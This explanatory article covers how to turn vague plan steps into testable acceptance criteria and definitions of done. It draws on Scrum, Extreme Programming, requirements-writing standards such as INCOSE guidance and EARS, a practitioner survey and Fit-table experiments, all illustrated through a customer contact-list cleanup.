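# Acceptance criteria and definitions of done for vague plan steps

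## What are acceptance criteria and definitions of done?

The plan step "Tidy the customer contact list" describes a job but not when it is finished. Acceptance criteria and definitions of done are written conditions that determine when work is finished. Acceptance criteria apply to one piece of work, while a definition of done is a standing list that a team applies to all its work. Both took their present form in software development, but people now also write them for other kinds of work, such as marketing copy.

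Suppose a sales manager gives the step to two careful people, each with a copy of the same spreadsheet. The first corrects misspelt names, puts the phone numbers into one format, merges rows that look like duplicates and deletes every customer who has bought nothing for five years. The second makes the same corrections but merges and deletes nothing. Instead, she marks the suspected duplicates in a new column and leaves the decision to the manager. Both lists are tidier, and both people can fairly claim success. Whether the manager agrees depends on what she wants the list for, which she never wrote down. If she plans to win back lapsed customers in the spring, the first list is missing the people she needs. If she needs a short list to ring through tomorrow, the second still contains suspected duplicates and inactive customers.

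Without an agreed definition of "done", one member of a software team may use the word to mean that the code exists, another that it has passed its tests, and another that it is ready for release, as the training firm Mountain Goat Software points out. Agile Alliance's *Definition of Done* records that programmers have a stock reply to colleagues who claim to have finished, asking whether they are "DONE-done".

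A few terms keep the parts of the problem separate.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the contact list |
|---|---|---|
| Plan step | One item of a plan, in ordinary language, for someone or something to carry out | "Tidy the customer contact list" |
| Executor | The person or AI system that carries out the step | The assistant who edits the spreadsheet |
| Checker | The person, test or AI system that decides whether a condition holds | A formula that counts repeated email addresses |
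| Acceptance criterion | A pass-or-fail condition that one particular piece of work must meet before anyone accepts it | No two rows have the same email address |
| Definition of done | A standing list of conditions that every piece of a team's work must meet before it counts as finished | For any file the team edits, a backup of the old version exists and the change log has an entry |
| Completion condition | Any condition for calling work finished, whether an acceptance criterion or an item in a definition of done | The email condition and the backup condition both qualify |
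| Exclusion | A statement of what the step must not change, produce or include | The marketing-consent column stays as it is |
| Method constraint | A requirement on how the executor works, such as the order, the tools or whose approval comes first | The manager approves each merger before the assistant makes it |
| End state | How things stand when the executor stops | The spreadsheet as the assistant leaves it |
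| Run record | The log of what the executor did on the way there | The spreadsheet's edit history |

Exclusions and method constraints are easy to confuse because both restrict the executor. The exclusion in the table concerns the result, so the manager can test it by comparing the consent column before and after. The method constraint concerns how the work is done, which she can't check from the finished spreadsheet because it looks the same whether or not she approved each merger first.

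### One piece of work or all of it

The best-known account of the definition of done comes from Scrum, a framework in which a small team works in sprints, fixed periods of a month or less, and draws its work from an ordered list called the product backlog. *The Scrum Guide* (Schwaber and Sutherland, 2020) describes the definition of done as "a formal description of the state of the Increment" when the Increment meets the product's quality measures. An Increment is a usable addition to what the team has already built. The 2020 text is still the official version, according to Scrum trainer Vizdos in *Scrum Guide Revisions*.

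If a backlog item doesn't meet the definition of done, the team may not release it or even show it at the sprint review, the meeting where stakeholders inspect the sprint's results. The item goes back on the backlog. If the wider organisation has a standard definition, every team must follow it as a minimum. Otherwise the team must write its own, and teams working on the same product must share one definition.

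The Scrum.org article *A Simple Example Of A Definition Of Done* (2021) defines acceptance criteria as the conditions that work must satisfy before a user, customer or other stakeholder accepts it. The 2020 Scrum Guide does not prescribe them for single items or use the phrase "acceptance criteria". A reply to Flavio's (2019) question on a Scrum forum quotes a line from an earlier edition that backlog items "often include test descriptions that will prove its completeness", but that line is no longer in the guide. Another Scrum.org page, *What is the difference between the DoD and Acceptance Criteria?*, describes acceptance criteria as a valuable practice that is not technically part of Scrum.

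*Acceptance Criteria Aren't Enough* (2024) gives an example of an acceptance criterion: a search feature must return results in batches of no more than twenty-five. For a definition of done, it suggests that all automated tests pass and that the necessary documentation is complete. The batch limit is irrelevant to a login page, but the tests and documentation matter whatever the team is building. Acceptance criteria are also less detailed than test cases. One criterion may lead to many tests, and Mountain Goat Software advises against copying all of those tests into the story.

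According to the same article, a team can renegotiate acceptance criteria in the middle of a sprint as it learns more, and it can release work that fails some of them, but it cannot lower its definition of done. Including "meets all acceptance criteria" in the definition of done is therefore a mistake, because it makes the negotiable criteria fixed. Jocham, Coleman and Sutherland (2025) also say in *Scrum Guide Expansion Pack*, a supplement to the 2020 guide, that a team that has to compromise during a sprint can do so on an item's acceptance criteria but not on the general quality standard.

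By this standard, a contact spreadsheet with uniform phone numbers, a backup and a log entry would count as done even if it still contained duplicates. That is tolerable in Scrum because the unfinished part returns to the backlog and the team can take it up in a later sprint. If the cleanup is a one-off plan step, the duplicates will remain unless somebody schedules time to remove them.

The example also shows that acceptance criteria matter more than a definition of done for a vague step. Both people could have made a backup and updated the log, and their lists would still have differed as much. A definition of done sets a minimum quality for all work but doesn't specify what "tidy" means here. Only conditions specific to the item can do that, and Scrum leaves these optional.

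Definitions of done in actual use can also constrain how the work is done, which the official wording does not. Schwaber and Sutherland define a state and leave the way of reaching it to the "sole discretion" of the developers. Yet *Acceptance Criteria Aren't Enough* includes approval of the code by at least one other team member, and *What is a Definition of Done?* gives a sample list for a marketing case study that requires the featured client to review the draft and approve the final version. An approved draft may have exactly the same text as one nobody looked at, so these requirements constrain the method unless "state" is stretched to include having passed a review.

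### Where the two practices come from

Conditions for accepting work are older than agile development, a family of methods, including Scrum, for building software in short cycles with frequent feedback. Testers have long used exit criteria, the conditions that must hold before they declare a set of tests complete. *Entry Criteria and Exit Criteria*, a text on managing tests, treats "definition of done" as the usual agile term for exit criteria. The two are not identical, since exit criteria determine when a testing activity is complete, while Scrum's definition of done describes a product.

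The Project Management Institute's *Disciplined Agile Glossary* defines acceptance testing as formal testing to determine whether a system satisfies its acceptance criteria and to let the customer decide whether to accept it. This definition does not rule out a customer rejecting a system that meets every criterion.

Project managers use a related document, the scope statement, which sets out what a project will deliver, the criteria for accepting the deliverables and, in a separate section, what the project will leave out. Exit criteria and Scrum's definition of done have no standard section for these exclusions. Agile teams tend to handle them more informally. Mountain Goat Software recommends asking what is out of scope for each story so that the work doesn't grow unnoticed during the sprint.

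Today's acceptance criteria descend directly from the story cards of Extreme Programming, an agile method that took shape in the late 1990s. Customers briefly described each feature they wanted on an index card. On a sample card titled "Create Account" in Methods and Tools (2002), the user enters a username, a password and an email address, and tries again if the username is taken. The card doesn't specify what makes a password acceptable, because the customer would supply such details later.

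Ron Jeffries, one of the method's early practitioners, summarized this arrangement as "card, conversation, confirmation", a formula Agile Alliance dates to 2001. In *Essential XP*, Jeffries explains that the card only identifies the requirement and reminds everyone of it. The customer conveys the requirement itself by talking with the programmers, when they estimate the story and again when they schedule it. The confirmation is the acceptance test. At the start of each short work period, the customer tells the programmers how she will confirm that they have done what she needs. They build the feature and usually the tests as well, and at the end they show her the tests running. So the programmers are the executor, and the checker is a test whose content the customer chose.

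In 2003 Bill Wake condensed the advice on writing good stories into the acronym INVEST, which stands for independent, negotiable, valuable, estimable, small and testable. Anyone who writes a testable card implicitly promises to understand the wish well enough to write a test for it. If a customer cannot think of a test, Wake says, the story may be unclear, it may not describe anything she values, or she may need help with testing. One of these is true of a sales manager who cannot say how she would check for "tidy", and it is worth finding out which before anyone opens the spreadsheet.

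Wake's article also contains an early definition of done, although he does not use the term. Programmers divide a story into smaller tasks, and for these he proposes the question "can we mark it as done?" He says the team's answer should include that the task does what it should, that it has tests, and that someone has cleaned up the code. Agile Alliance traces the practice from a 2002 article by Wake on the inconsistent use of words such as "done", through a slide titled "The story of Done" in 2003 Scrum training materials, to exercises for trainees in 2005. By 2007, displaying the definition of done as a checklist on the team-room wall was widespread.

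### What the conversation was for

In the original design of user stories, the written words carried a small share of the meaning. *Extreme Programming Installed*, as quoted in O'Reilly's *Stories Are Promises for Conversation*, recommends writing a couple of sentences on the card and calls the conversations between customer and programmers "by far the most important" component. The phrase in O'Reilly's title comes from Alistair Cockburn, another early agile writer. In *Beyond Story Cards*, Shore (2005) told software engineers that the card was a great planning tool but a "lousy tool for communicating requirements". Wake says a good story is not an explicit contract, because the customer and programmer will work out the details together during development.

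None of them thought conversation was enough. Jeffries added the third part of his formula, the test, because no amount of discussion or documentation makes people certain enough about what to build. The test catches misunderstandings that remain after the conversation. Programmers learn from the conversation what the test is meant to protect, and they settle its final details there with the customer.

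For the definition of done, Agile Alliance puts much more weight on the written text. According to its glossary, a definition that remains only a shared understanding may lose much of its effectiveness, because a good part of the value lies in "an explicit contract known to all members of the team". This conflicts less with Wake's view than it seems to. A team can write down once, for all its work, that tests must pass and documentation must be complete, but what a customer wants from a particular feature changes as people talk about it, so a description fixed early will often be wrong.

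Even so, Jeffries complains in *Three-C's Revisited* that people increasingly write requirements documents on the card. His team's rule was that anyone who ran out of room needed a smaller card. Today he would start with the conversation, put the detail into concrete examples that a computer can run where possible, and perhaps not use a card. Mountain Goat Software, in guidance it updated in August 2026, still holds that criteria should clarify the conversation, not replace it. It considers a new story's vagueness useful because adding detail too early wastes effort and can keep a team from finding a better solution.

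Even a clear acceptance criterion depends on what people have discussed but not written down. Suppose the criterion is that no two rows of a contact list have the same email address. An assistant who has talked with the manager may know that three brothers who run a family firm buy separately but share the firm's email address. He will see that the criterion needs an exception and ask about it. A contractor or an AI system with only the written criterion could merge the brothers into a single customer, and the list would still meet the criterion.

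## How is a loosely worded step given a testable ending?

The criterion about repeated email addresses began as the single word "tidy". Several decisions lie between the two, and any that the writer skips will fall to the executor. Published methods for writing requirements arrange these decisions differently, but combined they give roughly this order:

1. Find the vague word. In "Tidy the customer contact list", it is "tidy".
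2. Name the object it acts on. The manager could mean the rows, the spelling of the names or the layout of the columns. Suppose she means the rows, because some customers appear twice.
3. Choose something about the object that a person or a program can observe in the end state, such as repeated email addresses.
4. Set a threshold. Zero repeats suits a list of a few hundred rows, though she might tolerate twenty in a list of a hundred thousand.
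5. Name the data and the checker. A formula will count repeats in the email column of the finished spreadsheet and ignore differences in capital letters.
6. Look for a result that would pass and that she still would not want. If there is one, change the criteria and look again.

Mountain Goat Software recommends first asking what would make the product owner, who decides what a Scrum team should build, reject the work. The sales manager might answer that she would be annoyed if anybody got two calls and furious if a customer vanished from the list. The first answer shows what she means by "tidy", and the second is an unwanted result to look for in step 6.

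She should normally choose to observe a result rather than a way of working. In *Creating better acceptance criteria for user stories* (2015), a UK government team explains that it keeps solutions out of its criteria and decides on them as late as possible. The team warns that fixing an approach before the developers have considered the problem leads to poor delivery. By that advice, "No two rows share an email address" is a better criterion than "Run the remove-duplicates command", which would also leave the manager unsure whether the command had worked.

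### Finding the vague word

Requirements engineers, who write specifications for products such as aircraft and software, keep lists of words to avoid. The *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), lists vague terms such as "several", "nearly", "sufficient", "adequate", "reasonable" and "appropriate". It also lists escape clauses such as "where possible" and "if necessary", which let the executor decide how far the requirement applies, and open-ended clauses such as "including but not limited to", which leave the list of duties unfinished. The guide discourages absolutes that nobody can achieve, such as 100% reliability, and recommends giving each quantity a range of acceptable values.

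The international standard on requirements, which engineers usually cite as 29148, also has a clause on wording. The current edition is ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), reviewed and confirmed in April 2025. *Rapid Quality Assurance with Requirements Smells* (Femmer, Méndez Fernández and colleagues, 2016) takes eight kinds of troublesome language from the 2011 edition: ambiguous adverbs and adjectives, comparatives, superlatives, subjective language, loopholes, non-verifiable terms, negative terms and pronouns. One of its examples is a sensor that must work with "sufficient accuracy". Another is a property that the software must have "as far as possible", which can cause serious trouble at acceptance because it leaves so much room for interpretation.

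Femmer and colleagues also built a program to search for such language and tested it on documents from three companies (Daimler, Wacker Chemie and TechDivision) and on students' work. On average, 59% of the passages it flagged were real instances, and it found 82% of the instances present, although the figures varied a lot. In an earlier study that they review, Krisch and Houdek showed practitioners the results of a search for weak words, and only 12% of the hits were justified. A writer can use a search like this to find sentences to reread, but most of the weak words it finds may be harmless in context.

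Checking a step against INCOSE's word lists can also miss the word that matters. "Tidy" isn't on the lists, which give examples and don't claim to be complete. *Requirement Pitfalls*, a guideline for software teams, advises having several colleagues and stakeholders review each requirement, since consensus is the only definitive test for ambiguity. If the manager had asked her two careful assistants what they were about to do, she would have learned that one planned to delete lapsed customers and the other did not.

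How to fix a vague word depends on what kind of word it is. A table in Jama Software's *Writing Good Requirements* pairs common vague words with remedies. "Several" needs a number, "minimize" needs the highest and lowest acceptable values of some quantity, and "seamless" needs specific, observable characteristics. For "reasonable," the advice is only to explain how to make the judgment, which implies that some vague words will stay.

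### Three criteria for the contact list

Suppose the original list has four rows. Ortiz has two of them, with the same email address, one from 2023 and one from 2026. Lee and Khan have one row each.

The manager begins with the criterion that no two rows share an email address. The assistant can meet it by deleting every row, because a formula that counts repeated addresses will return zero for an empty list.

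The manager therefore adds a criterion that every customer in the original list must still have a row. The empty list now fails, but the assistant could still delete Ortiz's newer row and keep the one from 2023, which has a phone number Ortiz no longer uses. So she also requires the assistant to keep the more recently updated row where a customer had two.

| End state | No two rows share an email address | Every original customer still has a row | The more recently updated row survives |
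|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Original list, unchanged | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Ortiz's 2026 row deleted | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Ortiz's 2023 row deleted | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Three of these four end states meet the email criterion, but the manager wants only one of them. Each extra criterion requires more data, though. To check that every customer is still there, someone has to save a copy of the original list before the assistant starts. To check which row survived, the checker needs a record of when each row last changed.

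Two of the criteria conflict for the three brothers who share their family firm's email address. The email criterion allows only one row with that address, while the criterion about customers requires a row for each brother. An assistant who cared only about passing could blank out the address in two of the rows. The list would then meet all three criteria, but the firm would be harder to reach.

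Still, the conflict is useful because the manager now has to decide whether "customer" means a person or an email address. She can also list the addresses that more than one customer may use. But many different lists would satisfy her criteria, and none of the criteria protects the marketing-consent column.

### Four formats

The manager could write all this as plain sentences. She still has to make the decisions when she uses an established format, but the format has a fixed place for each answer, so a missing one is easier to see.

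Dan North, a programmer, published Given-When-Then in 2006. He had worked it out with a business analyst, Chris Matts, as part of behaviour-driven development, in which teams specify software by describing what it should do. The "given" lines set out the situation, the "when" line names an event and the "then" lines state what must follow. North's standard example is a cash machine. Given that the account is in credit, the card is valid and the machine contains cash, when the customer requests cash, then the machine must debit the account, pay out and return the card. A scenario for the contact list could read:

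> Given two rows have the same email address
> And one row dates from 2023 and the other from 2026
> When the assistant finishes the step
> Then exactly one row has that address
> And it is the row from 2026

Programmers can turn each line into code that sets up the situation, triggers the event and checks the outcome. *Given When Then* (Fowler, 2013) describes the format as a style of representing tests, though its advocates prefer to call it a way of specifying behaviour.

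North suggests a check for gaps in *What's in a Story?*. If the same givens can lead to a different outcome, a given is missing. The scenario above fails this check because it doesn't state that both rows belong to one customer. If they belonged to two of the brothers, both rows should stay. A scenario covers only the case it describes, so a step with many exceptions needs many scenarios. North suggests splitting a piece of work that has more than about five or six scenarios.

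Suzanne and James Robertson's Volere method gives each requirement a measurement called a fit criterion. According to The Atlantic Systems Guild's *Atomic Requirements*, this measurement must allow people to test, without subjective judgment, whether a solution fits the original requirement. O'Reilly's *Fit Criteria and Rationale*, a chapter of the Robertsons' book, replaces the untestable requirement for a rope "of a suitable size" with one for a rope 2 centimetres in diameter and 2 metres long.

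The Volere template also has separate fields for a one-sentence description of the requirement and for its rationale. For the contact list, the description might be "The list is tidy", and the rationale might be that the sales team will ring every customer in the spring and nobody should get two calls. The fit criterion would then be that each customer has exactly one row. Writing down the rationale takes little effort and lets a reader notice when the measurement no longer serves the purpose. The rope especially needs a rationale, because a weak cotton cord of the right dimensions would pass even if the buyer meant to tow a car with it.

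Given-When-Then and the fit criterion suit conditions that either hold or do not. Tom Gilb designed his planning language, Planguage, to cover qualities that come in degrees, such as reliability or ease of use. Gilb (2005), in *How to Quantify Quality*, separates the Scale, which defines what the number means, from the Meter, a practical way of obtaining it. The writer then marks levels on the scale. Past records where things stood before, Fail marks the level that counts as failure, and Goal and Wish are targets. With invented figures, the contact list might get this entry:

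> Scale: percentage of customers who answer at the phone number in their row
> Meter: an assistant rings 50 customers, chosen at random, up to three times each
> Past: 70%
> Fail: 80% or less
> Goal: 90% or more

This reading of "tidy" is more demanding than the three criteria, which a list full of dead phone numbers could satisfy. Gilb's advice is "Don't choose the easy Scale, choose the powerful Scale", meaning the one that gives the most direct control over what stakeholders need. Counting repeated addresses takes a second and ringing fifty people may take days, but the calls are a better test of whether the manager's team can reach customers, which is why she wants the list. Gilb also recommends building qualifiers into a scale, such as the place, period or type of customer, so that whoever sets a target has to state which ones it applies to.

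EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, consists of five sentence patterns that engineers at Rolls-Royce published in 2009. The examples below are adapted from their work on engine controls.

| Pattern | Keyword | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always applies | None | The control system shall prevent engine overspeed |
| After an event | When | When the aircraft commands continuous ignition, the control system shall switch it on |
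| Unwanted situation | If, then | If the airspeed fault flag is on, then the control system shall use modelled airspeed |
| During a state | While | While the aircraft is in flight, the control system shall keep fuel flow above a set rate |
| Optional feature | Where | Where the control system includes overspeed protection, it shall test that protection before dispatch |

In *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues gave unwanted situations their own pattern because, in their experience, these were a major source of early omissions and expensive rework. The manager's rule about the more recently updated row omits one such situation, when a customer's two rows have the same date. In EARS form, she could write: "If a customer's two rows have the same date, then the assistant shall keep both and mark them for the manager." Keeping both rows would break the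 email criterion, so it would need an exception for marked rows.

To test the patterns, Mavin and colleagues rewrote 36 requirements from the European certification rules for aircraft engines. They split up compound requirements, which raised the total to 47, and cut the average length from 36.9 words to 25.6. By their own count, the rewriting eliminated five of eight common problems, including untestability, and reduced the other three, which were ambiguity, vagueness and wordiness. The sample was small, and they acknowledge that vagueness is a matter of opinion.

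### Criteria that are vague or wrong

One of the rewritten engine requirements reads, "The Engine Control System shall not cause unacceptable thrust or power oscillations." It fits its pattern, but nobody can test it until someone states how large an oscillation is acceptable, so the claim that rewriting eliminated untestability is too generous. Mavin and colleagues regard some vagueness as inherent in high-level requirements and hard to remove before the accompanying design decisions are made. That is a fair account of how engines get designed, but it means someone must still decide later what to accept.

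Other authorities do the same. North's cash-machine scenario depends on a "valid" card, and he later wonders about an expired card that the customer can't use but the machine should still return. INCOSE lists "appropriate" among the vague adjectives to avoid, then tells writers to choose measurable targets "appropriate to the entity". The manager's criteria contain a negative statement about pairs of rows and the word "every", which is one of INCOSE's suspect absolutes, but a checker with the right data can apply both.

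*Requirement Pitfalls* recommends a glossary for vague terms that a writer cannot avoid, but the definitions will contain words that may need defining too. Examples are often quicker. Mountain Goat Software suggests asking for one or two, because they expose hidden assumptions better than abstract statements do. If a discount applies to "eligible" customers, the team should ask for an example of a customer who is eligible and one who is not. The manager could clarify "customer" in the same way by pointing to Ortiz's two rows, which represent one customer, and the brothers' three, which represent more than one. Two examples won't settle every case, but they give the executor and the checker the same starting point.

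Some qualities, such as warmth in the plan step "Write a warm letter to lapsed customers", seem to have no natural threshold. Gilb holds that all qualities can be expressed as numbers. When a quality is too broad for one scale, he divides it, so "environmentally friendly" becomes separate scales for air, water, earth, predators and animals. But his scale for air is the percentage of days in a year when the air is fit for everyone to breathe, and he doesn't define "fit" there, so somebody still has to judge each day before the days can be counted.

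The manager could send the letter to fifty people and require that forty rate it as warm, but that test would also depend on human judgment. For a single letter, it is simpler to make the manager the judge and call the letter warm enough when she has read it and agrees to sign it. This is still a pass-or-fail condition with a known checker. Its weakness is that the writer can't apply it in advance and may need several drafts to find out what the manager likes. INCOSE's definition of a verifiable requirement also includes a judge, since the proof must satisfy "the approving authority".

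A criterion can also be precise but wrong. In *What's in a Story?*, North describes an account holder with a balance of $10 who asks for $20. The scenario requires the machine to refuse and the balance to be $20 afterwards, so software that correctly left it at $10 would fail. One of Gilb's worked examples has a similar mistake. His scale is the percentage of delivered goods, by value, that consumers return for repair or replacement, and his goal is 50%, with "or more" implied. Taken literally, the company meets this goal when consumers return at least half of the goods by value.

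In the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 standard, requirements verification confirms that a requirement is well formed, and requirements validation confirms that it defines the right system, as the stakeholders intended. A reader checking only the form would have little reason to question $20 or 50%. North's mistake is the easier one to catch, because it is in a concrete case and anyone with a bank account can work out the correct balance.

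The manager's rule about the more recently updated row could go wrong less visibly. If an automatic import put an old phone number in one of Ortiz's rows last week, that row has the latest date even though it is the least accurate. The checker will still report a pass, because the rule uses the date as a stand-in for accuracy.

Gilb expects first attempts to have such faults. He says colleagues and field tests should provide early feedback for improving whatever scale a writer starts with. Chalmers' *Adaptation based on Tom Gilb's list* has a blunter version, "Bad numbers beat good words", because people can at least improve a poor number systematically. That depends on someone checking the results while they can still be undone. A team that pursued the 50% target for returned goods would do more damage than one told vaguely to keep returns low. For the contact list, the manager can have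 the assistant work on a copy and stop after the first fifty rows. She can then check what passed and rewrite the criteria before the assistant deletes anything from the real list.

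## Do these practices help human teams?

The sales manager had to think about her criteria, save a copy of the original list and do a trial run on fifty rows. There is some evidence that such effort helps. Most software practitioners who have used a definition of done say it was valuable, and in several small experiments students understood or changed software more accurately when they had acceptance tests to read. But none of these studies measures whether written conditions make different executors' results more alike, and the manager's problem is that her two assistants' results differ.

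Teams were hanging definitions of done on their walls by 2007, but when Silva and colleagues reviewed the literature ten years later, they found only eight relevant studies, four of which mentioned any benefits. They concluded that the field needed more and better empirical work. In their follow-up survey of 20 people from 16 countries, 80% had a written definition. In most cases, the team had created the definition and it changed during the project.

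### What practitioners report

In a later, larger survey, *On the Benefits And Problems Related to Using Definition of Done*, Kopczyńska, Ochodek and colleagues (2022) analysed answers from 137 practitioners in 45 countries. They recruited people they knew to have agile experience and posted invitations in agile groups on LinkedIn, Facebook and MeetUp between February and September 2020. Each respondent described one project that had used a definition of done. Scrum teams made up 89% of the sample, and more than half of respondents had over ten years' experience.

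Of the 137 respondents, 128 (93%) rated the definition of done as valuable to their project, and 88 of those chose "definitely valuable". Respondents also said whether it had produced each of 19 possible benefits. They most often said that it helped the team complete work items (93%), assure quality (92%), make sure that activities other than coding took place (90%), pass all the quality checks (90%) and keep the product releasable (86%). Fewer said that it reduced rework (61%) or manual testing (32%).

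These results are opinions from people with a reason to favour definitions of done. For example, 76% said that fewer bugs reached users, but nobody counted the bugs. The survey targeted only people who had used a definition of done, and those who had found it useless had little reason to spend 17 minutes (the median time) answering questions about it. Of the 276 people who started the questionnaire, 139 gave up, 96 of them after the first question. Kopczyńska and colleagues suspect that those who finished were the most interested in the topic.

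Respondents who reported more of one benefit also tended to report more of the others. A good definition of done may bring many benefits, or people who like the practice may credit it with whatever went well. A survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

There was no comparison group either. Thirty-one respondents said the lack of a definition of done had led to missed deadlines, arguments over what "done" meant and poor quality on other projects. This is some evidence that projects need one, but projects without one may also be badly run in other ways.

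### Problems with the definitions

According to the survey's abstract, half of the projects struggled with a definition of done that was infeasible, incorrect, unavailable or creeping (growing uncontrollably). But these were the four least common of the 19 problems the researchers asked about, and several others affected about three quarters of the projects.

| Problem | Share of projects |
|---|---|
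| Items were difficult or slow to implement | 77% |
| Team members understood the definition differently | 76% |
| Items were difficult or slow to verify | 75% |
| The organisation had trouble defining a universal standard | 71% |
| Items were imprecise | 70% |
| Items were missing | 66% |
| Items were impossible to verify | 65% |
| There were too many items | 61% |
| Team members did not care about the definition | 59% |
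| The definition was creeping | 52% |
| The definition was unwritten or unavailable | 47% |
| Items were incorrect | 46% |
| Items were infeasible | 46% |

"Struggled" is too strong a word for these figures, because they include respondents who said the problem did little harm, or even some good by prompting a correction. The survey measures serious harm separately, but its numbers are slightly inconsistent. An unwritten or unavailable definition appeared in 47% of projects and reportedly did significant harm in 48%, although the harm figure can't be the larger one as Kopczyńska and colleagues define the two measures. Imprecise items also scored high for harm, at 47%, but the harm figures are at best a rough guide.

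Some of the problems are visible in the definitions that 24 respondents shared. These contained 143 items, many of them about tests and code reviews. One item required the "burndown", a chart of the work remaining, to be "as close to deadline as possible", which is imprecise and impossible to verify. Another required only that automated tests be "written", when the team presumably wanted them to pass. Seven of the 24 definitions required acceptance criteria to be met, although *Acceptance Criteria Aren't Enough* advises against including this. With so few definitions, the results depend heavily on who shares them. *A questionnaire on the use of the definition of "done"*, a Scrum forum post by the team behind the 2017 review, lists regulatory compliance among the most popular types of criteria, but only one of these 24 definitions mentioned it.

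Creeping and infeasible definitions fail in different ways. A creeping definition may contain only reasonable items but have too many of them. A team that adds a condition after each mishap and never removes one will spend more and more of its time checking. A single infeasible item is enough to cause problems, because the team must either ignore it or never finish. People who get used to ignoring one item may also take the others less seriously, though the survey didn't test this.

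Twenty-three respondents explained how they had dealt with such problems. Eleven said the team had solved them itself, six mentioned meetings or other direct discussion, and two thought the team needed a coach or Scrum Master (the person who helps a team apply Scrum). The most common change was to clarify the items, though one project dropped its definition. The researchers also propose a checklist for judging whether the items are verifiable, identified, relevant, up to date, precise, correct, unambiguous and satisfiable. They based it on the problems in the survey and have not tested whether it prevents them.

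The researchers also looked for links between problems and benefits. Where problems were more serious, respondents were less likely to say that the definition of done helped them pass all their quality checks. They were also less likely to say it reduced bugs where its items were unclear, unverifiable or unwritten, or where the team didn't care about them. These links were weak to moderate, with an average correlation of about −0.23 on a scale from −1 to 1. The 19 problems and 19 benefits make 361 pairs, so about 18 would pass the survey's test of statistical significance by chance even if the problems and benefits were unrelated.

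By contrast, respondents whose items were difficult or slow to implement were more likely to report many of the benefits. The researchers suggest that quality takes time and money, so a demanding definition is harder to meet but also brings more benefits. They also suggest that teams with quality problems may value a definition more. If the first explanation is right, effort alone is a poor reason to drop a condition. For example, calling fifty customers to test the contact list is a nuisance, but it may still be worth doing.

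### Experiments with tables of examples

Most of the experimental work comparing people with and without acceptance criteria concerns Fit, the Framework for Integrated Test, which lets analysts write acceptance tests as tables. Each row gives example inputs and the result the software should produce. Programmers can connect the table to the software so that a program runs every row and colours the result green or red.

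*Talking Tests* (Ricca, Torchiano and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which 15 master's students at the University of Trento read six requirements for a library's lending system. Each student received three requirements as text alone and three as text with a Fit table. Eight students had tables for the odd-numbered requirements, and the other seven had them for the even-numbered ones. Everything was on paper, so nobody could run the tests. After reading each requirement, students answered one question about it. The researchers had deliberately put ambiguities in the text, based on real ones from another software project.

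In the first requirement, the library's software calculates a member's number by adding the day, month and year of birth and subtracting the number of letters in the person's name. If another member already has that number, the software subtracts one more. Students had to work out the number for Tino D'amico, born on 5 April '93. The text was unclear about whether to use 93 or 1993 and whether the apostrophe counts as a letter. Six of the eight students who had the table gave the expected answer, 1991, but none of the seven without it did.

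| Requirement | Correct with a table | Correct with text alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 7 |
| 2 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 8 |
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 2 of 7 |
| 4 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 8 |
| 5 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 7 |
| 6 | 3 of 7 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 27 of 45 | 8 of 45 |

Overall, the students got 60% of the questions right with tables and 18% without. The difference was statistically significant for requirements 1, 3 and 4 taken separately, but the tables made little or no difference for requirements 2 and 5. The significance test for the overall result is less reliable because it treats all 90 answers as independent, although each student gave six of them.

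The students averaged 8 minutes 23 seconds per question with a table and 7 minutes 48 seconds without. This difference was not significant, but with only 15 people the experiment could easily have missed a modest slowdown. It also measured only reading time, not the time needed to write the tables, which would be the larger part of the work for the manager.

The result is also hard to interpret because, where the text was ambiguous, a table could supply information that the other students didn't have. An extra sentence such as "use the four-digit year" might have helped just as much. So the experiment supports adding concrete details to a vague requirement, but it doesn't show that a table is the best place for them.

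*Using acceptance tests as a support for clarifying requirements* (Ricca, Torchiano and colleagues, 2009) described two experiments with students, one at Trento and one at the Polytechnic of Turin, and again found better understanding without significant extra effort. The Trento experiment may be the one from 2007, in which case only the Turin experiment is new.

*The Use of Executable FIT Tables to support Maintenance and Evolution Tasks* (Ricca, Torchiano and colleagues, 2008) tested whether the tables help people change a program to meet a requirement, which is harder than answering a question about one. Master's students were asked to make two corrections and two larger changes to a pair of Java programs, and this time those with tables could run them. The tables helped the students do the work correctly and had no significant effect on time, though Ricca and colleagues called these results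 preliminary. *Are fit tables really talking?* (Ricca, Di Penta and colleagues, 2008), which reported three experiments, also found more correct work and no significant effect on time. How much the tables helped depended on the developers' experience.

The exception is *Comparing Traditional and Web specific FIT Tables* (Marchetto and Ricca, 2008), which used a questionnaire to compare tables for traditional software with tables for web systems. It found no significant benefit for web developers, apparently mainly because the web tables were too complex. This fits the survey's finding that unclear items are a common problem, since a test that is hard to follow does little to clarify a requirement.

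Ricca is an author of all five of these papers, so they are not fully independent. In an earlier study by Melnik and colleagues in Calgary, teams of students built software from Fit tables over two weeks. The study also reported better understanding, but every team had the tables, so there was no comparison group. Students are a reasonable stand-in for junior developers, as Ricca and colleagues argue, but Ricca's group wanted a separate experiment before drawing conclusions about experienced developers. Because all these experiments used Fit, they don't show whether Given-When-Then scenarios would work as well.

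For the contact list, the experiments are more relevant than the survey, despite their size. The survey is about definitions of done, and the manager's assistants could not have learned from one what "tidy" meant. The experiments are about tests for one particular requirement, which is what her criteria are.

### Do executors' results become more alike?

Guidance for Large-Scale Scrum, a version of Scrum for several teams that share a product, claims that formally defining "done" "reduces variability".

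That claim comes from the framework's own description of the practice. It is plausible, but none of the studies above tests it. In the survey, which comes closest, 79% of respondents said the definition of done had helped stakeholders understand what "complete" meant, while 76% said that some team members understood the definition differently, so more than half must have reported both. Both can be true, since a definition can bring people's understanding closer without making them agree, but the survey doesn't show how much closer.

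The experiments measured whether students answered correctly, not whether they agreed. The seven students without a table all got D'amico's number wrong, but they may have agreed with each other by making the same mistake. Students with the right answer may also have disagreed about the rule. A student who uses the full year and ignores the apostrophe gets 1992, sees that another member in the question already has that number, and subtracts one. A student who uses the full year but counts the apostrophe as a letter gets 1991 directly. The researchers would mark both answers correct, but for Mario D'orth, who is also in the question, the first student would get 1974 and the second 1973.

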